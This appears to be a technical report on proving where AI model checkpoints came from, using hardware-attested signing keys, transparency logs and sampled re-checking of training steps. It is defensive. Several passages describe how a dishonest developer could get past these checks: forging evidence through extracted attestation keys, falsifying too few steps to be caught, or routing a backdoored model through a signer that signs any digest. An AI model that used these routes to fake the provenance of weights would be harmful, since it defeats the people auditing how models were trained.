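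Sakurai tested a prototype on rented Google and Microsoft machines, repeating each measurement at least 200 times. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for TDX, or 36 percent of the time for ordinary verification, and about 5.5 milliseconds for SGX. The SGX figure was only 4.5 percent of ordinary verification time, because ordinary verification there included a call to a remote service. Checking the organisation's revocation list added at most a millisecond, and registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. The design also covers AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's confidential VMs, though the Arm tests used an emulator. These figures cover only computation. The organisation's main expense is keeping people away from the machines, which can't be measured with a prototype.

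The scheme assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines and that nobody tampered with them on the way there. If a previous owner extracted a server's attestation key before selling the server, evidence forged with that key would carry a chip ID that the new owner has endorsed. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's identity when the server arrives, if the hardware allows this.

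Sakurai also excludes unknown flaws in the TEE itself, which would have included attacks such as Fabricked and BreakFAST before AMD learned of them. An intruder who took over the hypervisor on an endorsed machine could have forged its evidence from anywhere, with a matching chip ID. The same limit applies to Sakurai's argument that TEE Anchor also reduces diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS, which is based on the assumption that only a physical attack can expose the keys.

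Similar schemes existed already. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let an owner sign for a machine's identifier, but only for SGX and TDX. AMD can give a registered cloud provider its own kind of attestation key, which shows whose machine signed the evidence. Data Center Execution Assurance, another proposal, uses TPM security chips and reports 300 to 550 milliseconds for each TPM quote. Apple's ledger of its Google Cloud hardware serves much the same purpose for one company's fleet.

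### When the organisation is the suspect

TEE Anchor separates machines inside an organisation from machines outside it, which doesn't protect a recipient who suspects that the AI developer itself might sign a false checkpoint. The developer could register one of its own servers, attach an interposer, extract the attestation key and forge evidence for the approved training program. The chip ID would match because the developer had endorsed that machine. TEE Anchor's revocation list wouldn't prevent this, since the developer decides what goes on it.

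The endorsement has to come from someone other than the developer, and that party has to control the building where the hardware is kept. Imamura, who works in the same company laboratory as Sakurai, advises that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the attesting machine. A developer could rent servers from a cloud provider that endorses them and keeps the developer's staff away from the hardware. If the provider owns part of the developer or trains the model itself, recipients have less reason to rely on its endorsement.

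Proof of Cloud spreads this trust among several organisations, which run a registry together. Its members verify where a machine is, for instance by sending witnesses, and must approve each new machine by majority vote. Sakurai considers this burdensome compared with TEE Anchor, which lets one organisation decide alone. But the outside witnesses are what make the registry useful to a suspicious recipient. They can confirm a machine's location only on the day they visit, so someone still has to guard the machine for the rest of the training run.

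The Ritual engineer suggests running the same workload with several independent operators, so that one honest operator can expose a false result. Repeating a whole training run would multiply its cost, but a second operator could recompute selected stretches of training between checkpoints. They would have to make their calculations reproducible or agree on how much the weights may differ.

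## Systems that already sign or attest training outputs

Several tools already sign AI models. The one in everyday use shows who approved a model's files, while most of the research prototypes also record or check how the developer trained the model. The largest model the prototypes have handled so far has about 2 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion.

### Signing a finished model

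The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing. The format stores a signed manifest of file hashes in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged. Signers can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a public service that removes the need to guard a long-term key.

Signing with Sigstore takes five steps:

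1. The signing program hashes the model's files and writes the manifest.
2. It generates a new key pair (sk, pk), and the signer logs in through an identity provider.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links pk to the signer's identity.
4. The program signs the manifest with sk, which it never needs again.
5. It records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.

The signer can be a person or a workload, meaning an automated job with an identity of its own. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. It has therefore expired by the time most people check the signature, so the verifier uses the recorded signing time instead of today's date:

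accept = (the signature is valid) and (the identity is the expected one) and (the recorded time falls within the certificate's validity)

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the file that makes this possible. The file contains the manifest, the signature, the certificate, the log entry's identifier, a timestamp, and a proof that the entry is in the log, similar to the Merkle-tree proofs for Apple's software log. Someone who steals sk after the certificate expires can't backdate a signature, because a new entry gets the current time, though the verifier has to trust Sigstore to record that time correctly. An archived AWS attestation document needs this kind of outside evidence.

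When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software, it wrote that users could verify that they had "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This is true only if the developer signed the right files, since the signature can show that the files haven't changed since signing but not how they were produced. Signing with a workload's identity adds little evidence of provenance, because the certificate names the job but contains no measurement of its code or the machine it ran on.

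Companies do use the format. According to Sigstore, NVIDIA adopted model signing for NGC, its catalogue of models and software, in July 2025.

### Four research systems

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, combines records of a model's development with TEE evidence. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves hashing and signing onto the GPU to make them faster. Two systems from September 2026 check a random sample of training steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) collects evidence about the data a model learned from, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a developer followed a procedure for protecting personal data.

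| System | Where the signing key is | What the developer can give a verifier | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | In a TEE | Signed records of each stage, with hashes of its inputs and outputs | Under 8% more training time |
| Sentry | In ordinary GPU memory | A signed hash of a model or dataset | 8.94 ms per signature, plus hashing |
| Training Witnesses | In obfuscated software on the trainer's machine | A signed record of every training step | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
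| TEE-certified private training | Not specified | A certificate for the final model | 4.4% to 14.9% more time on language tasks |

### Signing from a TEE

Atlas divides a model's development into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation. A monitoring program runs alongside the software for each stage. It hashes everything that goes in or comes out, and records the settings and the changes to the weights. At the end of the stage, it signs the record with a key generated in the TEE. Each record also includes hashes of the records for its inputs. In simplified form, the record for a trained model is

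record(model) = Sign(sk, [H(model), H(dataset), settings, H(record(dataset))])

A verifier can follow the hashes from a finished model back through its checkpoints to the original datasets. The records go into an extended version of Sigstore's transparency log, which checks their signatures and measurements before accepting them.

A verifier can learn from a valid chain which data, settings and software went into the model, as long as the signing key belongs to the measured environment. Spoczynski and colleagues put the public key in a token with the software measurements, but they don't describe placing the key's hash in the report data. Without that step, which would be easy to add, Atlas is open to the kind of relay attack that Goldman and colleagues described. Atlas therefore relies on the log's operator to accept only the right keys, and its threat model assumes that the operator is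 honest.

The threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which weakens the evidence if the developer owns the servers.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype with Intel TDX by fine-tuning two small language models. Most of the overhead came from generating the records. They describe the performance results as preliminary, the prototype doesn't attest GPUs, and they leave training across several TEEs to future work. The 8 percent figure is therefore a weak guide to the overhead for a run on thousands of servers.

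### Hashing and signing on the GPU

A signing program has to read every byte of a checkpoint. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that occupies 8.6 GB. At that speed, a single process would need almost nine minutes to hash the 173 GB checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model that Maurya and colleagues studied. Several processes could share the work, but the system would first have to copy the weights out of the GPUs.

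Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory by dividing them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashing many blocks at once, and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree. The fastest version of this method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry then copies the private key into GPU memory and signs there, so a developer can sign a checkpoint before saving it to disk.

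Signed datasets pose another problem, because training programs shuffle their data and often mix several sources. An ordinary hash changes if the examples arrive in a different order. For datasets, Sentry uses a hash that adds up the hashes of the individual examples:

D = h(x1) + h(x2) + ... + h(xn) (mod q)

The sum is the same whatever order the data arrives in. The GPU keeps a running total for each source and, after a full pass, compares each total with the one that source's supplier signed. An attested training program could use this method to confirm that it had read all of an approved dataset and nothing else.

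Sentry uses no TEE. It takes the signer's identity from Sigstore and assumes the signer is honest, so a verifier learns no more than it would from ordinary model signing. Anyone who can read the GPU's memory during signing can steal the private key. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that TEEs on GPUs could make some of this trust unnecessary.

NVIDIA's newer GPUs have a confidential mode, but their attestation reports wouldn't identify the signing program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU derives its attestation key much as an AMD processor does, and that its report identifies the firmware and driver. The code that loads the private key and starts the hashing comes from the virtual machine that controls the GPU, so a verifier would have to look for that code in the virtual machine's measurement.

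Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, criticise earlier GPU signing proposals for not attesting the computation itself. Their design puts hashing, signing and the model's computation inside one trust boundary, but only the faster hashing works today. The attestation depends on TDX Connect, an Intel extension that gives a confidential VM a secure direct channel to a GPU.

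### Checking a sample of the steps

Neither a program's measurement nor a checkpoint's hash confirms that the calculations during training were correct. To avoid the cost of repeating them all, Training Witnesses and the private-training system repeat only a random sample. If a trainer falsifies M steps and the system checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

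If a system checks each step with probability p = 1 percent, it has a 63 percent chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 100 steps and a 99.3 percent chance of catching one who falsifies 500. The trainer must not know in advance which steps the system will check, so both systems choose the steps only after the trainer has committed to a result.

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses for machine learning research, where readers often can't afford to repeat an experiment. For each training step, their software records a hash of the training data, and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The fingerprints after one step must match those before the next, so the trainer can't make an unrecorded update between steps.

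Hashing all the weights twice per step would be slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed, narrower matrix Q and hashes the much smaller product, WQ. Q is public, so Liu and Sharma tested whether a trainer could use it to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing the fingerprint. In their reported results, they detected every altered version.

The records form a chain with a new signing key for every step. In simplified form,

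signature(i) = Sign(sk(i), H(record(i), H(chain so far), pk(i+1)))

The software derives each new key, sk(i+1), from a hash of the current key, sk(i), then stops using sk(i). Since nobody can practically reverse the hash, someone who breaks in midway through a run might forge later records but couldn't recover the old keys to rewrite earlier ones. A separate long-term key signs the first record, which authenticates the whole chain. When the trainer saves a checkpoint, the software adds a hash of the checkpoint's complete weights to the chain.

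A verifier can use the chain to check whether the training data included particular text, such as the answers to a test. The trainer doesn't have to reveal the training method, but the verifier can check less if the trainer publishes the weights without the data. The largest experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and replayed 1 percent of the steps, with the overhead shown in the table.

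The software that holds the keys is the weak point because it runs on the trainer's own machine and is protected mainly by obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract the keys or imitate the program. But the trainer has full access to the program and plenty of time to study it, so obfuscation offers weaker protection than a TEE. In their security proofs, they instead assume a zkVM, software that produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, but they chose obfuscation for the working system because it is faster.

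Ge and colleagues do use a TEE. Their system certifies training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a model. At each step, the training program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a length C, then averages the gradients and adds random noise:

update = (sum of shortened gradients + noise) / (number of examples)

The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out while still claiming to protect its users. Running all the training in a confidential VM on an AMD processor would prevent this, but it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long on the language tasks. Ge and colleagues instead give the heavy work to an untrusted GPU:

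1. The GPU computes, shortens and averages the gradients, and sends the result to the confidential VM.
2. The VM randomly decides whether to check the step, usually with a probability of 10 percent.
3. If it does, it recomputes the result in the background.
4. The VM adds the noise and updates its copy of the weights. It also sends the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.
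5. After all the checks have passed, the VM releases the final model with a certificate.

Even when the trainer is honest, a GPU and an ordinary processor give slightly different results because they round and add numbers differently. The VM has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer could hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the differences found in checks and stop the run if the total exceeds a limit.

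With 10 percent of steps checked, a trainer who falsifies 50 steps has a 99.5 percent chance of being caught. Ge and colleagues chose 50 steps as the threshold after testing three attacks designed to make the model more accurate. Falsifying that many raised accuracy or text-quality scores by less than 1 point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. Planting a hidden behaviour in a model might take fewer steps, and a trainer who falsified only 10 would escape detection 35 percent of the time. Ge and colleagues also calculate that, in the worst case, a few falsified steps aimed at one person could weaken that person's privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

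A verifier learns from the certificate that the checked steps were consistent with the declared procedure. The protocol description doesn't specify which key signs the certificate, so a developer who adopted the system would still need to bind a key to the VM's evidence. All the tests used a single GPU, and the language models had only a few hundred million parameters. The overhead rose to as much as 30 percent when the VM checked 15 percent of steps. For a very large model, recomputing even a few steps on ordinary processors would probably be impractical.

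### The cost of confidential GPUs

If the GPUs themselves run in confidential mode, the whole calculation can take place inside TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from the vendor Confidential.ai, compared runs with and without confidential mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
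| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Inference on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.)

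The calculations inside each GPU ran at almost full speed, and the slowdown came from encrypted communication. Each instruction from the processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, which explains much of the loss for inference with standard software. Programmers can avoid most of this by sending instructions in large batches and copying results in the background, but not the encryption of data that passes between GPUs, which reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent. Training slows down more than inference because its GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results.

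Copying data out of a confidential GPU is also slow, at around 10 GB per second. If eight GPUs each held an equal share of the 173 GB checkpoint, they would need about two seconds to copy it to the server's main memory. That delay is small unless the developer saves a checkpoint at every step.

The larger uncertainty is the delay from communication between servers. Big training clusters usually let a GPU exchange data with the network directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through each server's processor. The benchmark used one server, so it didn't measure this delay. A run on 2,000 servers could slow down by considerably more than 13 percent. Ge and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's older A100 has no TEE support, and that encrypted transfers slow training substantially on the H100 and H200.

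The benchmark also excluded attestation time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured this on an Intel TDX machine with an H200 and found that its own attestation layer added only about 1 percent to the time needed to attest the processor and GPU. In normal use, that layer would sign with a private key from Trustee, the Confidential Containers key broker, but for the test the researchers installed the key by hand. The machine was also a pre-production model, whose evidence Intel's standard verification library can't check.

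### Whether anyone has done this at scale

No organisation is publicly known to have signed the checkpoints of a large training run with an attestation-bound key. A search of research preprints from June 2025 onward found no case, but it did not cover company announcements or news reports. A developer could also be doing this privately, so the search is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

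The necessary parts exist separately. Atlas signs training records with a key from a TEE, but only for small fine-tuning jobs. The Blackwell benchmark trained models about twenty times larger on confidential GPUs, but it measured only speed, not signing or attestation. Combining them for a frontier model would require confidential training across thousands of servers, which neither project measured.

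## Which design choices carry over to checkpoint signatures

All four deployed designs tie a key to measured software, but they differ in what they use the key for and how long they keep it.

| | RA-TLS | Nitro Enclaves | Private Cloud Compute | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key comes from | The enclave, at every start | The enclave, when the application chooses | The node, whose Secure Enclave protects it | The guest makes a temporary key; the secret it receives comes from outside |
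| What the evidence commits to | Measurement and a hash of the public key | Measurements and the whole public key, with optional data and nonce | Measurements and the node's public key | Measurements, configuration, and a hash of the nonce and public key |
| The key's job | Authenticating a TLS server | Receiving secrets, usually from KMS | Receiving users' requests | Receiving secrets from the broker |
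| Lifetime | Until the enclave restarts or replaces it | At most until the enclave stops | Many requests | Until the guest's next challenge |
| Who verifies | The connecting client | KMS or the customer's own service | The user's device | Trustee |
| What goes into a log | Nothing | Attested KMS requests, in the customer's private log | Software releases, in a public log | Nothing public |

(On Apple's newer servers at Google, a separate confidential VM holds the node's keys, and an append-only ledger lists the hardware.)

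Most of these keys receive encrypted data. The RA-TLS key signs, but only handshakes, which the client checks immediately. Someone may need to verify a checkpoint signature years after the signing machine is gone. PCC comes closest to this with Apple Reference Image, which Husain and Nguyen examined, because its final signature is on a photograph that the owner may keep indefinitely. Even there, the node's attested key is used to receive the photograph.

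No large training run is publicly known to have tested these choices, so we can only infer which of them suit checkpoints, based on how the designs work and how they have failed.

### What carries over unchanged

A signing program should generate its key pair inside the TEE, as an RA-TLS enclave does, and erase the private key after signing the last checkpoint so that nobody can steal it later. Old signatures can still be checked with the public key. Erasure therefore suits a signing program better than a server, which needs its private key for as long as it accepts connections.

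Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built something similar for AI models that answer questions about private data. Their program runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. It generates a signing key in memory, obtains hardware evidence for the key once, and then signs a record of each later computation. This costs significantly less than requesting new hardware evidence every time. In simplified form, the record for one answer is

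record(answer) = Sign(sk, H(prompt, record(input), record(model), answer), nonce)

where record(model) contains a hash of the model's weights. A training program could use the same structure, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as inputs and the new checkpoint as the output.

Duddu and He also hash the copy of each input held in protected memory, so that nobody can swap the data between hashing and use. A checkpoint signer should likewise hash the weights before they leave protected memory. Duddu and He also put many results in a Merkle tree and sign only the root, which would help with a model spread over many servers. If 2,000 servers each hashed their own part of a checkpoint, one signature would cover all the parts, and a recipient could check any one of them with 11 further hashes, or 352 bytes.

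Checkpoint signing can use the same method as deployed systems and put a hash of the public key in the attestation evidence, preferably through the list of claims in the newer RA-TLS format. That list also has room for the key's purpose and the training run.

Apple's practice of publishing accepted measurements carries over too. Without a public list, a developer could show auditors one signing program and run another. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests also putting hashes of the training datasets in an append-only log before training starts, so that the developer can't rewrite the record of the training data afterwards. Outsiders still learn little from a published measurement if they can't rebuild the program from source, as Dittmar and colleagues found with Apple's software.

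The signing key should also stay away from code that handles outside input. Apple's original nodes do the initial processing of requests in a separate address space, which limits what an attacker gains from a bug there. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* applies a stricter separation to certificate authorities. One enclave receives the request, confirms the applicant's identity and applies the policy, then signs an authorisation. Another enclave holds the authority's private key and produces the final signature. The platform measures each enclave separately, so engineers can change the policy without changing the measurement of the enclave that holds the key.

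For checkpoints, the drawback is that a signer outside the training program has no direct way to check the digests it receives.

### What needs changes

Only the live verifier who chose a nonce can rely on it. Anyone who reads the document later can't tell whether the nonce was random or the developer picked it in advance.

Later readers need a trusted record of time instead. Apple Reference Image provides for timestamp tokens that set both a lower and an upper bound on when the user took the photograph. A checkpoint signer could get the same two bounds from a public transparency log. It would include the log's latest root in the message it signs. Nobody could have known that root before the log produced it, so the signature must be newer. The log entry for the signature then sets the upper bound:

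time of the root ≤ time of the signature ≤ time of the log entry

Another option is a verifier who follows the run as it happens. Liu and Sharma's software streams its training records to a verifier because they are too large to keep on the training machine. Such a verifier could send nonces and would notice gaps. Everyone who came later would have to trust the verifier's account, so that account shouldn't come from the developer.

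Short certificates need a different kind of care, because an archive has no server that can supply new ones. The developer has to save these items while they are valid:

- the evidence and the claims behind its hash;
- every certificate up to the manufacturer's or cloud provider's root;
- the revocation lists and firmware version information of that date;
- the proofs that the evidence and signatures are in the log;
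- the reference values, with the software or audit reports that explain them.

The documents expire at different rates. Knauth and colleagues note that Intel's certificate for a platform is valid for years, so verifiers can reuse it many times. The version information and revocation lists change more often, and a developer who treats them as temporary files won't have them when someone needs them. Nitro has no revocation list to save, since AWS tells verifiers to disable that check. The archive then depends on a log entry from the few hours before the certificate expired.

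A key broker remains useful if it stops supplying signing keys. It could certify a key that the guest has made, or release something else that training requires, such as the key to an encrypted dataset. If the dataset's owner runs the broker and releases the key only to an approved training program, the owner's record of the release is independent evidence that the program had access to the data. The *KBS Attestation Protocol* already suits releasing dataset keys, because the guest's temporary key only has to last until the next challenge. The owner would still need other evidence that the program trained on the data.

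### What does not carry over

The repairs to attested TLS bind the evidence to a particular connection. A stored signature has no connection, so this choice doesn't carry over.

The loss is small. In a relay attack on TLS, the client sends its secrets to whoever presents the evidence. Someone who receives a checkpoint sends the signer nothing, and it doesn't matter whether a mirror site or an attacker passes the signature on. The signature covers the digest d, and no other file will match it.

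If a relayed signature covered only d, an attacker could still pass off a genuine checkpoint from step 10,000 as the finished model, or substitute one from a run the developer had abandoned. The signed message therefore also needs the run's ID and the step number.

A copied key is as dangerous here as in TLS, because the thief can sign any digest. A stranger could also run a public signing program under the same run ID on a different machine that verifiers accept. The developer should therefore endorse the signing key with an ordinary company signature at the start of the run.

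Connection binding is still useful during the run, because servers exchange intermediate results and fetch data over live connections. An attacker who diverted one of these connections might be able to copy weights or insert false results.

### A signature at step 40,000

Suppose a single TEE holds the signing program, on a platform where the certificate that backs the attestation evidence is valid for three hours, as Gonzalez reports for Nitro. The training run has the ID R17 and lasts 54 days. An independent organisation operates a public transparency log. The example starts with the checkpoint's digest, d, which is the hash of a manifest that lists all the checkpoint's files.

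On day 0, at step 0:

1. The program generates the key pair (sk, pk).
2. It writes a list of claims, C, which contains pk, the purpose "checkpoint signing", the ID R17, a hash of the training configuration, and the log's latest root.
3. It requests evidence E that commits to H(C).
4. The developer signs C with the company's ordinary key. Ten minutes after the platform issued E, the log accepts C, E, the certificates and the company's signature. This is the key entry.

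On day 20, at step 40,000:

5. The program computes s = Sign(sk, (R17, 40,000, d)).
6. The developer submits the signed message to the log straight away. This is the checkpoint entry.

On day 54:

7. The program signs a message which states that R17 has ended, and the developer logs it as the closing entry.
8. The program erases sk.

A recipient who downloads the checkpoint makes eight checks.

| Check | What it excludes |
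|---|---|
| The files match the manifest, and the manifest hashes to d | A damaged or altered checkpoint |
| s is a valid signature on (R17, 40,000, d) under pk | A signature by someone without sk, or a changed run ID or step |
| R17 and 40,000 are the run and step the recipient wanted | A genuine checkpoint offered in place of another |
| H(C) matches the evidence, and C names pk and checkpoint signing | A key that the attested program never presented, or presented for a different purpose |
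| The signature on E leads to the known root through unrevoked certificates | Evidence from outside the platform |
| The measurement, settings and firmware versions are acceptable | A different program, debug mode or firmware with known flaws |
| The company's signature on C is valid | A stranger's run of the same program |
| The log contains the key entry, the checkpoint entry and the closing entry, in that order | A backdated signature, or a later one from a leftover copy of sk |

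The closing entry is there because outsiders can't watch a program erase a key. They can read the code that does it, but that code might miss a copy in memory. If recipients refuse any signature logged after the closing entry, a surviving copy is of little use.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a shorter list of checks for signed records of single AI answers. An auditor, regulator or court would check the security chip's certificates, the signature on its evidence, the software measurements, the hash of the model and the hash of the answer. Each record includes a timestamp, but the five steps include no check for revoked keys and no independent record of time. This matters little for a dispute that arises within days, but whether evidence is still worth anything after its certificates expire depends on both.

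### Two years later, with the certificate expired

After two years the platform's certificate for E has long expired. A verifier who followed AWS's instructions would reject the evidence, because they require every certificate to be valid on the current date. The recipient should instead test the date of the key entry:

start of validity ≤ time of the key entry ≤ end of validity

The log accepted E ten minutes after the platform issued it, within three hours, so the test passes. If the developer had waited until day 20 and logged everything together, the test would fail, and the recipient couldn't rule out that someone had stolen the platform's signing key after the certificate expired and forged E with a false date.

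The checkpoint entry doesn't have to fall within those three hours, only between the key entry and the closing entry, because the program made the signature s with its own key, sk. But the evidence describes the program only at launch, so someone who took over the program on day 5 could have used sk on day 20 and passed every check.

The recipient also has to check revocation against both the saved lists and the newest ones available, because the saved lists show only which keys the manufacturer had revoked by day 0. If the key appears only on the new list, the old signature may still be good, depending on when the compromise began. The standard format for revocation lists has a field for that date, but the issuer may leave it empty.

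The signature algorithms have to last too. Husain and Nguyen report that Apple Reference Image ends with a hybrid post-quantum signature, which combines a conventional algorithm with one that should resist quantum computers. A checkpoint signer could use one for its own key, but the platform chooses the algorithm for the evidence, and AWS uses conventional ECDSA. If quantum computers eventually break ECDSA, a key entry logged before then would still show that E was not a later forgery. This works only if the log itself survives, so its operator would have to re-sign old records with stronger algorithms before the earlier ones fail.

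An ordinary company might not maintain all of this for decades, and recipients shouldn't have to depend on it. Recipients can store the evidence and log proofs alongside the weights. The evidence and proofs together take up far less space than a single checkpoint file.

### After someone breaks the platform

If researchers now find a flaw in the platform, the effect on the checkpoint depends on when attackers could first have used the flaw and what it let them do.

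| What attackers could do | Both entries older than the break | Key entry older, checkpoint entry newer | Both entries newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge evidence, but not reach the signer's memory | The signature stands | The signature stands | Worthless |
| Read the signer's memory | The signature stands | Doubtful, because a thief may have used sk | Worthless |
| Change the signer's memory | The signature stands | Doubtful, because the signer may have received altered weights | Worthless |

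("Worthless" here means that the signature no longer supports any claim about which program made it. The file may still be genuine.)

If the break happened on day 30, both entries predate it and the signature on the step-40,000 checkpoint is still valid. A thief who copied sk on day 31 could sign a false checkpoint for the same step, but its log entry would come after the genuine one. Recipients should therefore accept only the first entry for each step.

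If the break dates from day 10, the evidence for pk is still genuine, because the log accepted it before anyone could have forged it. The signature from day 20 can still be trusted if the attackers had only stolen an attestation key from another machine. But if they could access the signer's own memory, the recipient cannot tell a genuine signature from a forged one.

Erasing the key helps if the break comes after day 54. Attackers who can then read all of the machine's memory will not find sk. They can use a stolen attestation key to produce false evidence for a new key, but that evidence's log entry will be dated after the break.

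This assumes that someone can date the break, which is often impossible. Researchers publish a flaw on a known day, but others may have used it earlier. In 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting the root seed from AMD's Milan processors using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. A cautious recipient would therefore have to doubt a checkpoint logged in 2024, after the disclosure but before the paper.

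Attacks on the memory bus are even harder to put a date on, because the processors have had the weakness since manufacture. An early log entry is still useful against outsiders, who would have had to get into the building. It is almost useless against a developer who has owned the machine from the beginning, because that developer could have attached an interposer at any time.

9to5Mac reports that if Apple determines that someone may have compromised a camera sensor, it may revoke the sensor's earlier photo authentications. Apple then doesn't have to work out when the compromise happened, but it discards genuine signatures along with false ones. This could be a serious drawback for checkpoints, because revoking one signer would cast doubt on every checkpoint it signed during the run, and on the recorded history of any model that other people had built from them.

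A developer could reduce that risk by adding a second signing environment on another manufacturer's hardware. Both would hash and sign the same weights, and recipients would require both signatures, much as Apple requires evidence from two vendors on its Google servers. If an attacker broke one platform, recipients could still rely on the other signature. This helps only if each environment obtains the weights independently, because an environment that copied the other's digest would also sign any error in it.

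### Poisoned data and faulty code

A checkpoint can be unsafe to use even if it passes all eight checks and every key remains secret. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* describes a prototype that ties a deployed model to a verified checkpoint, but notes that it doesn't capture which datasets, transformations and alignment steps shaped the model. The paper also warns that small manipulations during training can plant hidden behaviours that persist.

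Logging the dataset hashes in advance would let investigators look up which runs had used a version of a public dataset later found to contain poisoned examples. The hashes would not prevent the poisoning. If the poisoned examples were already in the dataset when the developer hashed it, the program would train on exactly the approved data, and its signature would be correct.

Similarly, a training program that calculates its objective incorrectly can still produce a valid signature for every checkpoint in the run.

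Liu and Sharma's software records what happens in every training step. The trainer marks a function as the training step and wraps the model and optimizer with a few lines of code. A verifier can then learn that the function ran on particular data, but a person still has to read the function to decide whether it was the right one.

### The signer that signs anything

The example took d as given, and this conceals the most serious gap. Compare two signing programs:

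careful signer: train the model → d = H(weights in its own memory) → sign (R17, 40,000, d)

open signer: receive d from outside → sign (R17, 40,000, d)

The recipient's eight checks work the same way with either program, provided its measurement is on the published list. With the open signer, an operator can take a model with a hidden backdoor, hash its files, and submit the digest labeled as step 40,000. The key never leaves the TEE and the hardware works as designed, but the signed claim that the files came from that training step is false.

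Someone has to inspect the code, because writing "checkpoint signing" in the claims does not fix this. The inspection may be easier than it sounds, since the reader doesn't have to understand everything the program does. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting a program's persistent storage and outgoing communication and having outsiders verify its permissions. The equivalent for a signer is to restrict its input by giving the program no function through which an operator can submit a digest.

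The most direct solution is for one measured program to train the model, hash the weights and sign the hash. Recipients then have only one measurement to examine. But the key shares its environment with a large body of training code, and a bug in that code could expose the key.

The divided certificate authority suggests a compromise. One attested environment trains the model and hashes the weights in its own memory. It then signs an authorisation, and a small separate signer applies a rule such as this:

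sign d(n) only if the training environment's evidence is valid, and its key has authorised (R17, n, d(previous), d(n)), and n is greater than the previous step

In Unmitigated Risk's design, the enclave that authorises a certificate looks up the applicant's identity in authoritative sources. For a checkpoint, that source is the memory where training has just taken place. If the authorising program only passes on the operator's digest, the second environment adds complexity but no assurance. Recipients also have to check the training environment's measurement, so the key entry should contain attestation evidence for both that environment and the signer.

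*AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids the problem by restricting the user. Users can upload inputs and choose parameters, but they can't run their own code or log in remotely. A fixed workflow trains the model, hashes the files and signs a bill of materials, which lists the data, software and settings behind the model. The paper acknowledges that anyone who could run arbitrary code during training could bypass the attestation or falsify the record. Its prototype uses no TEE, so recipients have to trust whoever operates the service, although the design allows for adding one later. A company that sells fine-tuning could probably adopt such a workflow easily, but researchers who train frontier models change their code too often to accept a fixed one.

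EQTY's session-key scheme is more permissive. The operator can load bad code, but the signatures leave a record. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an auditor needs detailed logs with all the software and data to work out what ran. The scheme probably suits frontier training best, since researchers can keep changing their programs, but the auditor has an enormous amount to read. A recipient who gets neither those logs nor the signer's source code can't tell a signer that checks what it signs from one that signs anything.
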